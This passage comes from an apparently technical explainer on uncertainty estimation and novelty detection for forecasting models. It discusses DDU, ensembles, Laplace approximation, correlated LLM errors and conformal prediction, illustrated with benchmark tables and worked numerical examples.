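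In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues found that the Gaussian process was unnecessary. Their method, DDU, keeps spectral normalization but trains an ordinary softmax classifier, then fits one bell curve to the features of each class. The density of an input's features under these curves measures epistemic uncertainty, and the spread of the softmax probabilities measures aleatoric uncertainty. The researchers tested this separation on handwritten digits, some deliberately ambiguous, and on pictures of clothing. The softmax probabilities were spread out for ambiguous digits, as they should be, but their spread was arbitrary for clothing. The density separated clothing from digits in a residual network with spectral normalization, but the densities overlapped in two older designs without it.

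The table shows AUROCs from their tests, averaged over 25 runs, for networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Images of house numbers look very different from these photographs, while CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet contain similar photographs of other things.

| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 94.4% | 89.4% | 88.4% |
| SNGP | 94.0% | 91.1% | 90.0% |
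| DDU | 97.9% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Average of five networks | 97.7% | 92.1% | 90.1% |

DDU did about as well as five networks with a fraction of the computation, but it gained only two or three points over softmax when the new photographs were similar to the training ones. With networks trained on CIFAR-100, SNGP was worse than softmax at detecting Tiny ImageNet images (78.9% vs. 81.5%), while DDU reached 83.1%.

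A nonparametric alternative keeps every training case's features instead of fitting bell curves to them. It forecasts with the similarity-weighted average described earlier and uses the total similarity W as a measure of density. If W counts roughly how many close past cases there are, the standard error of a forecast p is about √(p(1 − p)/W), where p(1 − p) reflects chance in the outcomes and 1/W reflects the lack of data. For a forecast of 90%, the standard error is 3 percentage points when W is 100 and 30 points when W is 1. When W is 0.01, the formula gives 300 points, so the past cases are practically useless for predicting the new one. Like DDU, this method fails if the features have collapsed.

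### An unfamiliar case is not always a wrong prediction

A user may want to know whether a prediction is likely to be wrong, which is a separate question from whether the case is new. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) tested whether methods like SNGP and DDU could separate right from wrong predictions as images got worse. They applied 15 kinds of distortion at five strengths, and simulated driving scenes with rain and fading daylight. They call this property calibration, but it concerns only how predictions are ranked, not whether probabilities match frequencies.

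On distorted CIFAR-10 images, the AUROC for separating correct from incorrect predictions was 85% for an ensemble of networks, 83% for SNGP, 78% for softmax and 67% for DDU. On driving scenes, DDU scored 47%, slightly worse than guessing. Postels and colleagues conclude that SNGP was the only method of its family that consistently beat softmax, but the two scored about the same on the driving scenes (85.3% and 85.4%). They also found that stronger regularization in the distance-preserving methods did not reliably improve error ranking or novelty detection, which casts some doubt on whether preserving distance explains these methods' success.

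Postels and colleagues judged DDU's density alone, but it is meant to be used with the softmax probabilities, so their result is weaker evidence against DDU than it appears. Familiar inputs can still be ambiguous, such as a digit too blurred to read, and an unfamiliar rainy street may be easy to interpret. A high novelty score is therefore a reason to doubt the stated confidence, but it doesn't give the probability of an error.

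### Near and far novelty

Current detectors are good at flagging inputs that look very different from the training data, but they often miss new classes that resemble old ones. The standard comparison, *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), covers nearly 40 methods on ImageNet and divides unfamiliar images into near and far novelty. Even for far novelty, which method works best depends on the images. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports results for ResNet-50, an older network. On far novelty, maximum softmax probability had an average AUROC of 85.2%, compared with 74.3% for the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis distance did better on close-ups of textures, with 89.8% compared with 82.4%. It did worst on photographs of plants, at 63.7%, and reached only 69.3% on a varied collection of photographs.

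Stronger networks do much better on inputs that are very unlike their training data. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) ran 21 detectors of unfamiliar images on EVA02-L, an accurate image classifier. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images in each collection that the best detector for that collection accepted as familiar.

| Unfamiliar images | Accepted as familiar (FPR@95) |
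|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O, varied photographs | 5.8% |
| NINCO, checked by hand | 16.9% |
| SSB-hard, classes similar to familiar ones | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

These figures overstate how well the detectors would work in practice, since a user wouldn't know in advance which of the 21 to choose. But some of the older collections contain familiar objects by mistake, which lowers the score of a detector that rightly accepts them. Rozumnyi and colleagues built the last collection from 655 images mislabelled in ImageNet, such as a Denison barb (a small fish) labelled as an electric ray, and checked that each showed something outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. All of these images had once passed a human check as examples of a familiar class, so they are unusually hard to recognise as novel. The sampling error is below four percentage points, much too small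 to explain the gap.

The same study suggests that the problem for some large models is now a lack of names for what else a picture might show, rather than feature collapse. Models that match images with text can compare a picture with the names of familiar classes and with "negative" labels, which name things outside those classes. The familiarity score is the share of total similarity that goes to the familiar names. Rozumnyi and colleagues asked a language model for 20 close relatives of every class, which gave about 19,600 negative labels. Adding these labels cut the average share of novel images that eight models accepted as familiar from 78% to 59%, and the best model accepted 51%. When the researchers supplied the correct names of the novel objects, the average fell to 14%, so the features already held most of the necessary information. A developer who can list plausible new outcomes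 in advance may therefore gain more from the list than from a better distance formula.

### Inflated and broken benchmarks

Detectors trained on examples of novel data can perform far worse than reported when tested on a novel dataset they weren't trained on. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, fitted linear rules to separate familiar images from novel ones, then tested them on further images from the same novel datasets and on images from a different one. With the different dataset, the AUROC of a rule fitted to the network's features fell from 98.9% to 91.7% on ImageNet and from 94.5% to 74.7% on CIFAR-100. A method that used no novel data reached 80.8% on CIFAR-100 by comparing a case's distance to the closest class with the variance of its distances to all classes.

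Geometry explains the drop. A linear rule points from the familiar data towards the novel data it has learned from. If another novel dataset lies D standard deviations from the familiar data, at an angle θ to that direction, the rule separates the two by only D cos θ. Suppose D is 2, which allows an AUROC of 92%. Lee and Kang found an average cosine of 0.42 for rules that could tell which class an image was near, which would lower the AUROC to 72%. For rules that used only the sorted distances to the classes, the average cosine was 0.91, which gives 90%. Using novel data to choose a single constant caused no such loss. Developers can use past novel data to adjust a simple score, but they should test anything more flexible on a kind of novel data it has not learned from.

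A benchmark can also make a good detector look bad. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, got an AUROC of 33%, far below chance, on a collection of documents. The network had trained on the supposedly novel class, memos, and the data that defined familiarity also included memos, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After the network was retrained without memos, the detector's AUROC was 91%, slightly below the 94% for the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. The paper is a preprint by a single independent author, but the mistake is easy to make when a developer picks a similar class to create a hard test.

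### Can unlabelled data define novelty?

A developer can also try to measure novelty without a classifier's features, by training a generative model to estimate how probable each input is under the training data. However, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), among others, found that such models can rate unfamiliar images as more likely than familiar ones.

This can happen when data have many features. Suppose a case has 100 independent features, each following a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The density is highest where every feature is zero. But the squared deviations average 1 and so add up to about 100, which puts a typical case about ten standard deviations from that point. The density at the centre is about e⁵⁰ times the density at a typical case, although real cases are almost never near the centre.

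One reply is to flag densities that are unusually high as well as unusually low. In this example, most familiar cases have a squared distance from the centre between about 72 and 128, so a squared distance of 0 is as suspicious as one of 200. Li and colleagues object that a typical case can be defined in several ways, which can lead to different detectors, and that the choice among them can be arbitrary.

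They also argue that a better model of familiar data can be a worse novelty detector. In their example, familiar cases follow a bell curve around 0 and novel ones a bell curve around 2. A correct model of the familiar data ranks cases by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of about 86%. A wrong model, centred far to the left, would rank larger values as more novel and reach 92%. But if the novel cases were centred at −2 instead, the wrong model would score 8%, while the correct one would still score 86%. Someone who doesn't know where novel cases will lie is therefore better off with the correct model.

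There are also limits that no method can overcome. Lee and Kang, citing Fang and colleagues (2022), say there is no general theoretical guarantee that a rule fitted against one kind of novel data will work on another. Novel cases can also overlap with familiar ones. If 40% of novel cases have inputs distributed exactly like familiar ones, no score can separate them from familiar cases better than chance. Even with perfect detection of the other 60%, the AUROC is 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 50% = 80%. Without any overlap, novel cases can still fall among the unseen inputs that the detector accepts. A detector that accepted no unseen inputs would avoid this, but it would be useless because it would flag every new case.

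Although these limits rule out a detector that works for every conceivable kind of novelty, a developer may still be able to build one for the kinds they have reason to expect, such as larger debts or colder winters, provided that the inputs differ from those in the training data.

### The objection that detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that softmax scores measure only whether a network is unsure which known class to choose, and feature distances only whether its features are unusual. Neither measures whether the case came from a different process than the training data. Photographs of several familiar objects make a classifier unsure, so softmax scores separated them from novel photographs with an AUROC of only about 60%. The classifier was as sure of striped textures as of familiar images, so softmax scores were close to chance at telling the two apart.

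Feature distances also work less well because most features are irrelevant to any given novelty. When Li and colleagues used the novel data to keep only the most useful combinations of features, the Mahalanobis distance improved by over ten percentage points on average. But the combinations that were best for one dataset made detection worse on others, much as Lee and Kang's fitted rules failed on new datasets.

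They tested several common fixes and found drawbacks in each. Training a network to be unsure about a set of unfamiliar images reduced its accuracy by over 10% on distorted or redrawn versions of familiar objects. They gave a classifier of keyboards and porcupines an extra class for "anything else", using cups and skyscrapers as examples. It correctly put bottles and cans, which resemble cups, in the extra class, but did badly on hamsters and mice. Performance improved slowly with model size. Even the largest model they tested, trained on internet-scale data, had more than five percentage points of error that they attribute to indistinguishable features.

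They call this remaining error irreducible, which is too strong because they measured it with a linear classifier that had access to both familiar and novel features. A curved boundary or an earlier layer of the network might separate the two better. Balachandran's memos also show that some apparent failures come from how researchers build a test and disappear once they correct it.

A novelty score can still be useful without answering the exact question. Doctors take temperatures even though a fever doesn't prove that a patient has an infection. With a strong network, the best score missed only about one in 80 unfamiliar plants. Li and colleagues note that users often want a network to cope with a mild change, such as images from another hospital, instead of flagging it. A forecaster needs to know whether past cases are still a reliable guide. Li and colleagues' criticism is most convincing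 as a warning that a low novelty score doesn't prove this, especially when the new case could resemble an old class.

### Detecting a changed rule from outcomes

Novelty scores computed from inputs alone can't detect a change in the rule linking inputs to outcomes, so a low score doesn't mean the forecast is reliable. Detecting such a change requires comparing forecasts with outcomes.

A simple monitor adds up the forecast probabilities in a batch of cases and compares the total with the number of events. If pᵢ is the forecast for case i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the test statistic is

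Z = Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) / √( Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) )

When the forecasts are calibrated and the outcomes are independent, Z is usually between −2 and 2. Suppose a lender predicts a 5% chance of default for each of 400 borrowers. The expected number of defaults is 20, with a standard deviation of about 4.4, so the lender might raise an alarm at 30 or more. If the forecasts are correct, this happens in about 2% of batches. If the true default rate has doubled to 10%, it happens in about 96%.

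Smaller batches give a faster but less reliable answer. With 100 borrowers and an alarm at 10 defaults, the false-alarm rate is about 3%, but the monitor detects a doubled default rate only 55% of the time. When outcomes tend to occur together, as defaults do in a recession, Z varies more than the formula implies, so the lender would need a higher threshold.

The main drawback is delay. If the lender makes 100 loans a month and needs a year to find out whether each borrower defaults, it needs four months after the rule changes to make 400 loans and another 12 months to learn the last outcome. By then it has made 1,600 loans using forecasts that no longer hold. In Oda's experiments, described earlier, late outcomes also delayed detection. An early sign such as a missed first payment could shorten the wait, as long as it still predicts default under the new rule.

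Monitoring outcomes also requires repeated cases. A lender can use it to detect that its model has stopped working, but someone forecasting a single election or currency crisis has no outcome to check the forecast against until the event happens.

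## Using disagreement between models to estimate uncertainty

Before the outcome of a one-off event is known, a forecaster can still check whether other models make the same prediction. Networks that fit the past cases equally well may give different answers about a new one. If they do, the past cases don't determine the answer, and a single network's 95% confidence does not reveal this. If the networks agree, either the past cases do determine the answer or the networks share a mistake.

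### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is a set of networks that differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they process the training cases. The developer trains each network on the whole training set, using a proper score as the loss, and averages the networks' probabilities for a new case. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommends five networks. It also reports that performance was worse when each network was trained on its own random resample of the data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct cases.

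When the outcome is a quantity, each network outputs a mean and a variance. The ensemble's variance is the average of the networks' variances plus the variance of their means, which measures how much the networks disagree. Suppose three networks predict that a bearing will last 110, 120 and 130 weeks, each with a standard deviation of 6 weeks. The average variance is 36 and the variance of the means is 66.7, so disagreement accounts for most of the total variance of 102.7. The ensemble's standard deviation is the square root of that total, or about 10 weeks.

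### A three-model example

For a classifier, the usual way to split the uncertainty is with entropy, which measures how evenly a forecast spreads its probability over the options:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy is 0 bits for a certain answer and 1 bit for an even split between two options. As Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, sets it out, the entropy of the averaged forecast has two parts:

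total uncertainty = average entropy of the individual forecasts + disagreement

Researchers usually treat the average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement as epistemic. The table shows the formula's results for three borrowers, using three networks' forecasts of whether each will default.

| Borrower | Three forecasts | Averaged forecast | Total (bits) | Average entropy | Disagreement |
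|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60%, 60%, 60% | 60% | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |
| B | 95%, 75%, 10% | 60% | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| C | 97%, 98%, 99% | 98% | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.003 |

Borrowers A and B both get 60%. The networks agree that A could go either way, but they have learned different rules that disagree about B, so more data on borrowers like B should help. The prediction for borrower C looks safe, but the three networks would give the same numbers if they were all wrong for the same reason.

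### Many predictions from one network

Monte Carlo dropout removes the need to train several networks. Dropout is a training technique that reduces overfitting by switching off a random selection of the network's units for each case. Developers normally stop using it after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, keep using it, run the same case through the network many times and average the outputs. The spread of the outputs measures disagreement. When the network predicts a quantity, they add a constant to the variance of the outputs to represent noise in the outcome.

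Gal and Ghahramani illustrated this with about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii. The ordinary network confidently predicted a senseless value for a point far beyond the data. With dropout left on, the prediction was still senseless, but the wide range around it was a sign of uncertainty. The width of the range depended on the network's design. For a version with tanh units, which level off for large inputs, they plotted eight standard deviations instead of two to make the range visible.

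The Laplace approximation can start from a network that someone else has trained. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) describes the steps. The developer measures how sharply the training loss curves upwards as the weights move away from their trained values, then fits a bell curve over the weights, with covariance equal to the inverse of that curvature. If the curvature for a single weight is 25, its variance is 1/25 and its standard deviation is 0.2. If the curvature is 1, the standard deviation is 1, because the data constrain that weight much less. The developer then draws sets of weights from the bell curve and averages their predictions, or uses a formula that approximates the average.

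A full covariance table for millions of weights would be enormous, so developers simplify it or apply the method only to the last layer. Packages such as *laplax* (2025) automate the work. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) reports that the last-layer version took 23 seconds to fit in tests on CIFAR-10 photographs. It then classified the test set in 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for the ordinary network and at least 100 seconds for versions covering every layer.

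### A ceiling on confidence

Kristiadi and colleagues show that a bell curve over the weights can stop a two-class ReLU network's confidence from tending to 100% far from the data. Let m be the average log-odds across the plausible weights and s their standard deviation. The probit approximation then gives

confidence ≈ σ( m / √(1 + πs²/8) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Far from the data, the log-odds grow linearly with distance, so doubling the distance roughly doubles their mean, m. It also doubles the effect of any error in the weights, so their standard deviation, s, doubles too. When m and s are both 1, confidence is 70%, compared with 73% if we ignore the uncertainty in the weights. When both are 5, it is 82% instead of 99.3%. If m and s stay equal as they grow further, confidence levels off at σ(√(8/π)), or about 83%.

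Far from the training data, almost every plausible set of weights gives a near-certain prediction. The averaged confidence is then approximately the share of weight sets that favour the leading class. If the average log-odds are one standard deviation above zero, that share is 84%, and the probit formula gives nearly the same value.

A ceiling of 83% is still far above the 50% that suits someone who knows nothing about such cases. The ceiling is 69% if m is half of s and 96% if m is twice s. In the earlier lender's model, the log-odds of default rise by 2 for each additional year's income that a borrower owes. If the standard deviation of that slope is 2, the ceiling is 83%. If the lender has many more past borrowers and the standard deviation falls to 0.2, the ceiling is above 99.9999%. More data on ordinary debts make the model more confident about extraordinary ones because every plausible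 set of weights continues the trend in a straight line. The method therefore accounts for uncertainty about how steep the trend is, but not about whether it continues.

Kristiadi and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by 100 and gave them to four two-class networks. Average confidence was 98.8% to 100% for the ordinary networks and 50.6% to 67.5% with last-layer Laplace. This is a large improvement, but the test favours the method because they had also used noise images to choose the width of the bell curve. Last-layer Laplace also lowered confidence on familiar images, from 99.9% to 79.4% for handwritten digits. Accuracy stayed the same because the probit formula never changes which of two classes is more probable, so the digit network probably became underconfident.

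The theorem covers only two classes. With ten classes and noise multiplied by 2,000, last-layer Laplace cut the CIFAR-10 network's confidence from 98.7% to 17.4%, but left the digit network's at 99.9%. Applying Laplace to every layer lowered the digit network's confidence to 55.6%. The 99.9% result doesn't fit Kristiadi and colleagues' statement that all the Bayesian methods performed well far from the data. When the CIFAR-10 network was shown house numbers, a more realistic kind of novelty, last-layer Laplace reduced its confidence from 62.5% to 45.9%. But the AUROC, which measures how well confidence separated the new images from familiar ones, rose only from 95.8% to 96.4%.

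### When disagreement grows and when it doesn't

Networks in an ensemble must make similar predictions near the training cases, because training penalizes errors there, but their predictions can differ elsewhere. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained ensembles on digits and tested them on letters, and trained others on pictures of dogs and tested them on pictures of other things. In both tests, the averaged predictions were more uncertain for the unknown classes, and adding networks strengthened the effect. Monte Carlo dropout still made near-certain predictions for some letters.

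The digit networks agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1, and all of them mistook it for one. An ensemble is less useful the more closely a new case resembles something it isn't.

Networks that start from different random weights can differ only in what their shared data and architecture don't determine. If all five of a lender's networks have learned to ignore a loan's currency, as in the earlier example of feature collapse, they will agree about a loan in a foreign currency. The five copies of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones all failed on Hurricane Lee. If the rule linking inputs to outcomes changes, networks trained on data from before the change will also keep agreeing.

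Networks that drift towards a constant answer on unfamiliar inputs are another likely source of false agreement. For example, five flood forecasting models that fall back on the same 1% base rate will show no disagreement.

### A forecast of the 2008 crisis

*Uncertainty in financial crisis prediction*, a post by Page on the Bank of England's staff blog, applies the same idea to financial crises, which have few precedents. Page built a Bayesian neural network, which learns a mean and a standard deviation for every weight instead of a single value, using data on 18 advanced economies from 1870 to 2017. He held out one case, the United Kingdom in 2006, and ran it through the trained network 200 times, drawing new weights each time. The average probability of a crisis in 2007 or 2008 was 83% (unrelated to the ceiling above), with a fairly narrow 95% interval.

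The crisis came, and Page concludes that the network was right with a high level of certainty. But the test held out only one country in one year, so the training data still included the 2006 figures for the other 17 economies, some of which went into the same crisis. The network therefore had close matches to learn from that no forecaster in 2006 could have had. The narrow interval shows only that the 200 sets of weights gave similar predictions, as we would expect with such training data. A fair test would hold out the whole episode, for example by training only on data up to 2003. The network might still give a high probability, but its interval would probably be much wider.

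The method suits the problem because crises are rare and a single estimate of each weight hides how little the data reveal about them. However, the post doesn't show how the network behaves without hindsight.

### An ensemble or a larger network?

Ensembles often stay better calibrated than single networks when inputs change, as the tests on distorted photographs showed. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) question whether disagreement is the reason. They trained ten ensembles on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, then tested them on familiar photographs and on newly collected or distorted ones from the same classes. Disagreement was higher on the new photographs, but the difference almost vanished when they compared familiar and new photographs on which the individual networks were equally unsure. Disagreement had risen because each network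 was less sure, which a user could have learned from one network.

Averaging several models' forecasts improves the Brier score by the variance of those forecasts, so the models' disagreement measures the benefit of averaging. If borrower B defaults, the three forecasts of 95%, 75% and 10% have an average Brier score of 0.29, while the averaged forecast of 60% scores 0.16. The difference of 0.13 equals the variance, and would be the same if B repaid. Abe and colleagues argue that a larger network brings the same benefit. They compared an ensemble of four networks with one wider network that was about equally accurate. The two improved on a single small network for largely the same photographs, with a correlation of 0.81 on familiar photographs and 0.76 on new ones.

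This is strong evidence about ordinary changes in photographs, but weaker evidence about novel events, because the right answer in all these tests was still one of the known classes. The tests don't show what happens when a network trained on digits sees a letter. Abe and colleagues also report that exact Bayesian inference does give more disagreement on unfamiliar data than on familiar data at the same level of individual uncertainty, so the fault may lie with how ensembles approximate it. They warn against treating disagreement as a separate measure of ignorance, but still regard ensembles as a reliable way to improve a network, partly because training one large network to match an ensemble isn't always easy.

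### Why disagreement can shrink in large networks

Disagreement may also be harder to see in larger models. Kirsch first studied ensembles made of smaller ensembles by training 24 networks on CIFAR-10, grouping them, and measuring disagreement between the groups' averages instead of between single networks. As the groups got larger, disagreement on images of house numbers collapsed and slowly became less useful for detecting that those images were novel.

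Averages from different groups of networks can agree closely on an unfamiliar case even when the individual networks disagree. Suppose the probability that a network gives such a case varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Averages of 12 networks then have a standard deviation of only 30/√12, or about 9 points. Averaging adds no information about the case, and comparing the averages doesn't reveal the disagreement within each group.

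Kirsch suggests that a wide network acts like an ensemble internally, by averaging over many units. When he widened the layers of small networks trained on digits, accuracy stayed about the same and disagreement between networks fell, both on digits and on pictures of clothing. He also split one wide network into ten overlapping parts that disagreed nearly as much as the members of a real ensemble. These results are consistent with the explanation but, as he says, don't prove it.

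Less disagreement needn't mean worse detection. In the digit tests, wider networks were slightly better at separating clothing from digits, because disagreement fell on digits as well. But Kirsch reports that Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) found that detection got significantly worse with width in similar networks trained on CIFAR-10. Because larger networks disagree less, a threshold chosen for small networks may let novel cases through when a developer switches to larger ones, even if the larger networks rank cases just as well. The largest networks in these tests were image classifiers, so it remains a conjecture that the same applies to large language models.

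### Asking one language model many times

Few users can afford to train five large language models. The cheapest substitute is to ask one model the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in how it chooses words, and see how much the answers vary.

Semantic entropy measures disagreement between free-text answers by grouping those that mean the same before calculating the entropy. Suppose a model predicts a central bank's next decision ten times, in different words each time. Six answers mean that the bank will raise rates, three that it will hold them and one that it will cut them. The entropy is 3.3 bits if every answer is counted separately, but 1.3 bits if they are grouped by meaning. The second figure is the relevant one because differences in wording, such as "raise" and "increase", don't reflect uncertainty about what the bank will do.

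All these samples come from the same weights, so they are a weaker substitute for an ensemble than they may seem. They show how undecided one model is, but not how a different model trained on the same evidence would answer. They also don't distinguish chance from ignorance, since a model could split its answers evenly both on a coin toss and on a word it doesn't know. A model that has settled on a bad analogue will repeat it, as the agent did in both runs of the Iran question.

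### Asking different language models

Using models from several companies should help if their errors differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of this, compared the answers of over 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a second set, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

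More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. On the first set, agreement on errors was about 13 percentage points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, but only 2 points higher when they came from the same company. On the second set, a shared company or architecture mattered slightly more than accuracy. Picking the best model from each company may therefore give less diversity than expected.

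Some shared errors may come from faulty questions. If the answer key is wrong, two good models that both choose the right option are marked as making the same mistake, and this would affect accurate models most. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists flawed questions among the possible causes, along with similar training data and common misconceptions. It compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions, and all four were wrong on six of them. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, each also tended to repeat it across samples. The sample is small and not every comparison was statistically significant, but the result suggests that repeated sampling and a second model can both fail on the same question.

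A recent test on Colombian law found even more overlap. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. That comparison is a little unfair to voting, because nobody knows in advance which model will be best and weak models lower a vote's accuracy even when their errors are unrelated, so the 87% is better evidence that the models fail together. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but this is weak support for the paper's conclusion that the models collectively know the answers. If the questions had four options, at least one of 15 independent random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time.

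Correlated errors limit how much adding models can improve a forecast. If five models' errors are equally large and independent, averaging their forecasts cuts the variance of the error to a fifth. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 60% of the original, and even a thousand models couldn't get it below the 50% that two independent models would reach.

These studies used questions with known answers, but forecasting agents can also share errors, as they did when they all relied on industry forecasts for *Moana*. In such a case, adding an agent with access to different evidence would be more useful than adding one with different weights.

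A forecaster can measure how much two models' errors overlap before relying on their agreement. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) gives a method that samples each model repeatedly and pairs every answer from one with every answer from the other. The overlap is the number of pairs with the same wrong answer divided by the number with at least one wrong answer. Suppose each model answers a question five times. One gives a particular wrong answer three times, the other gives it twice, and the remaining answers are right. Of the 25 pairs, 6 share the wrong answer and 19 contain at least one wrong answer, so the overlap is 6/19, or 32%. A low overlap on past questions makes two models a better check on each other, but they could still share a weakness that those questions did not reveal.

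## Prediction intervals when the future differs from the past

A forecaster's uncertainty can also be estimated from its own past errors, without using other models. If nine in ten past forecasts of a bearing's life were within 15 weeks of the truth, it seems reasonable to put ±15 weeks around the next one. Conformal prediction turns this idea into a guarantee that holds for any network, even a poor one. But the guarantee assumes that the new case comes from the same process as the old ones, so it can fail for novel events.

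### Split conformal prediction

In the most common version, split conformal prediction, the developer trains the network on part of the data and keeps the rest as calibration cases. The network forecasts each calibration case, and the developer records the size of each error. With n errors and a target of 1 − α, the interval for a new case is

forecast ± the k-th smallest error, where k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up

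With 99 errors and a target of 90%, k is 0.9 × 100 = 90. If the 90th smallest error is 15 weeks and the forecast is 120 weeks, the interval runs from 105 to 135 weeks.

The proof requires the cases to be exchangeable, which means that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. The new case's error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the 99 old errors. The interval contains the outcome if the new error is among the 90 smallest, which has a probability of 90%. The proof does not require the network to be accurate. A poor network has large errors and so gets wide intervals.

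A finite 90% interval needs at least nine calibration errors, and with nine it has to use the largest. With eight, it would still need the ninth-smallest error, which doesn't exist, so the interval must be infinite.

### Average coverage and coverage on novel cases

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals. The 90% guarantee applies to average coverage, which can hide failures on novel cases just as average calibration can. If 5% of cases are novel and the 90% intervals miss all of them, 94.7% coverage on the familiar cases is enough to bring the average to 90%.

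The basic method makes this more likely because it gives every case an interval of the same width. A developer can instead divide each error by the network's estimate of its uncertainty, which widens the interval when that estimate is high. This helps with novel cases only if the estimate is higher for them, and often it isn't.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) recounts a proof that, without assumptions about the data, no method can usefully guarantee 90% coverage at every possible input rather than just on average. When inputs vary continuously, the intervals must have infinite average width at almost every input, because the past data almost never contain exactly the same input and outcomes could jump suddenly there. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results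 for intervals around the average or median outcome at a given input.

A weaker aim is 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 5% of cases. A forecaster can achieve this with 99.5% intervals, which miss at most 0.5% of all cases. Even if every miss falls in one such group, the misses make up at most a tenth of its cases. But 99.5% intervals are much wider and need at least 199 calibration errors. Extending the guarantee to groups as small as one case in 1,000 takes 99.99% intervals and at least 9,999 errors. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better if the guarantee has to hold for every possible group.

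A developer who knows which groups matter can calibrate each one separately. But a 90% interval then needs at least nine past cases from each group, so this method doesn't work for a novel event, which has no past cases.

### Weighting the past errors

When only the mix of inputs has changed, a forecaster can restore the guarantee by giving more weight to the past cases that resemble the new ones. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, set each case's weight to the ratio of how common its inputs are among the new cases to how common they are among the calibration cases. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses the same ratio. The interval now uses the smallest error r for which

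(weight of calibration errors up to r) / (weight of all calibration cases + weight of the new case) ≥ 1 − α

The new case adds to the denominator but not the numerator because its error is unknown and could be arbitrarily large. The table shows the results for the same 99 errors when each has a weight of 1 and the target is 90%.

| Weight of new case | Total weight | 90% of total | Error that sets the interval |
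|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 90th smallest |
| 5 | 104 | 93.6 | 94th smallest |
| 11 | 110 | 99 | 99th, the largest |
| 12 | 111 | 99.9 | None, so the interval is infinite |

Above a weight of 11, all 99 errors together make up less than 90% of the total weight, so the interval is infinite. The calibration cases then provide no basis for a finite interval, and a developer could choose to withhold the forecast. Unlike the analogue forecasts, which became more confident with distance, this method becomes less informative as relevant past cases become rarer.

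Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted prediction intervals on measurements of the noise made by sections of aircraft wing. They set a 90% coverage target and used 5,000 random splits of the data. Ordinary intervals covered 90.2% of familiar cases but only 82.2% after the researchers changed the mix of inputs. Weighting raised coverage to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones.

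Unequal weights make the result less precise because a few errors carry most of the total weight. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of errors is (Σw)²/Σw². If 90 of the 99 errors have a weight of 0.5 and the other nine have a weight of 5, the effective number is only about 33.

### Where past and present barely overlap

In practice, the true weights are unknown, so the developer has to estimate them. The developer collects a sample of new inputs, whose outcomes need not be known, and trains a classifier to distinguish them from the calibration inputs. If the two samples are the same size and the classifier gives an input a probability p of being new, the input's estimated weight is p/(1 − p).

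This ratio is very sensitive to p when p is close to 1. An input with p = 0.90 has a weight of 9, which leads to the 98th error in the example above. With p = 0.92, the weight is 11.5 and the interval is infinite. Values close to 1 occur where past cases are scarce, so the classifier has the least evidence where its accuracy matters most. In the wing test, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, gave a probability of exactly 1 in about 2% of cases. To avoid infinite weights, Tibshirani and colleagues limited the probabilities to 0.99. The resulting maximum weight of 99 comes from their choice of limit rather than from an estimate.

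The wing test was also fairly easy. It had only five features, and the researchers made the new sample by redrawing cases from the existing data, so the inputs stayed within the old range. One of the two classifiers, logistic regression, assumed exactly the formula the researchers had used to create the shift.

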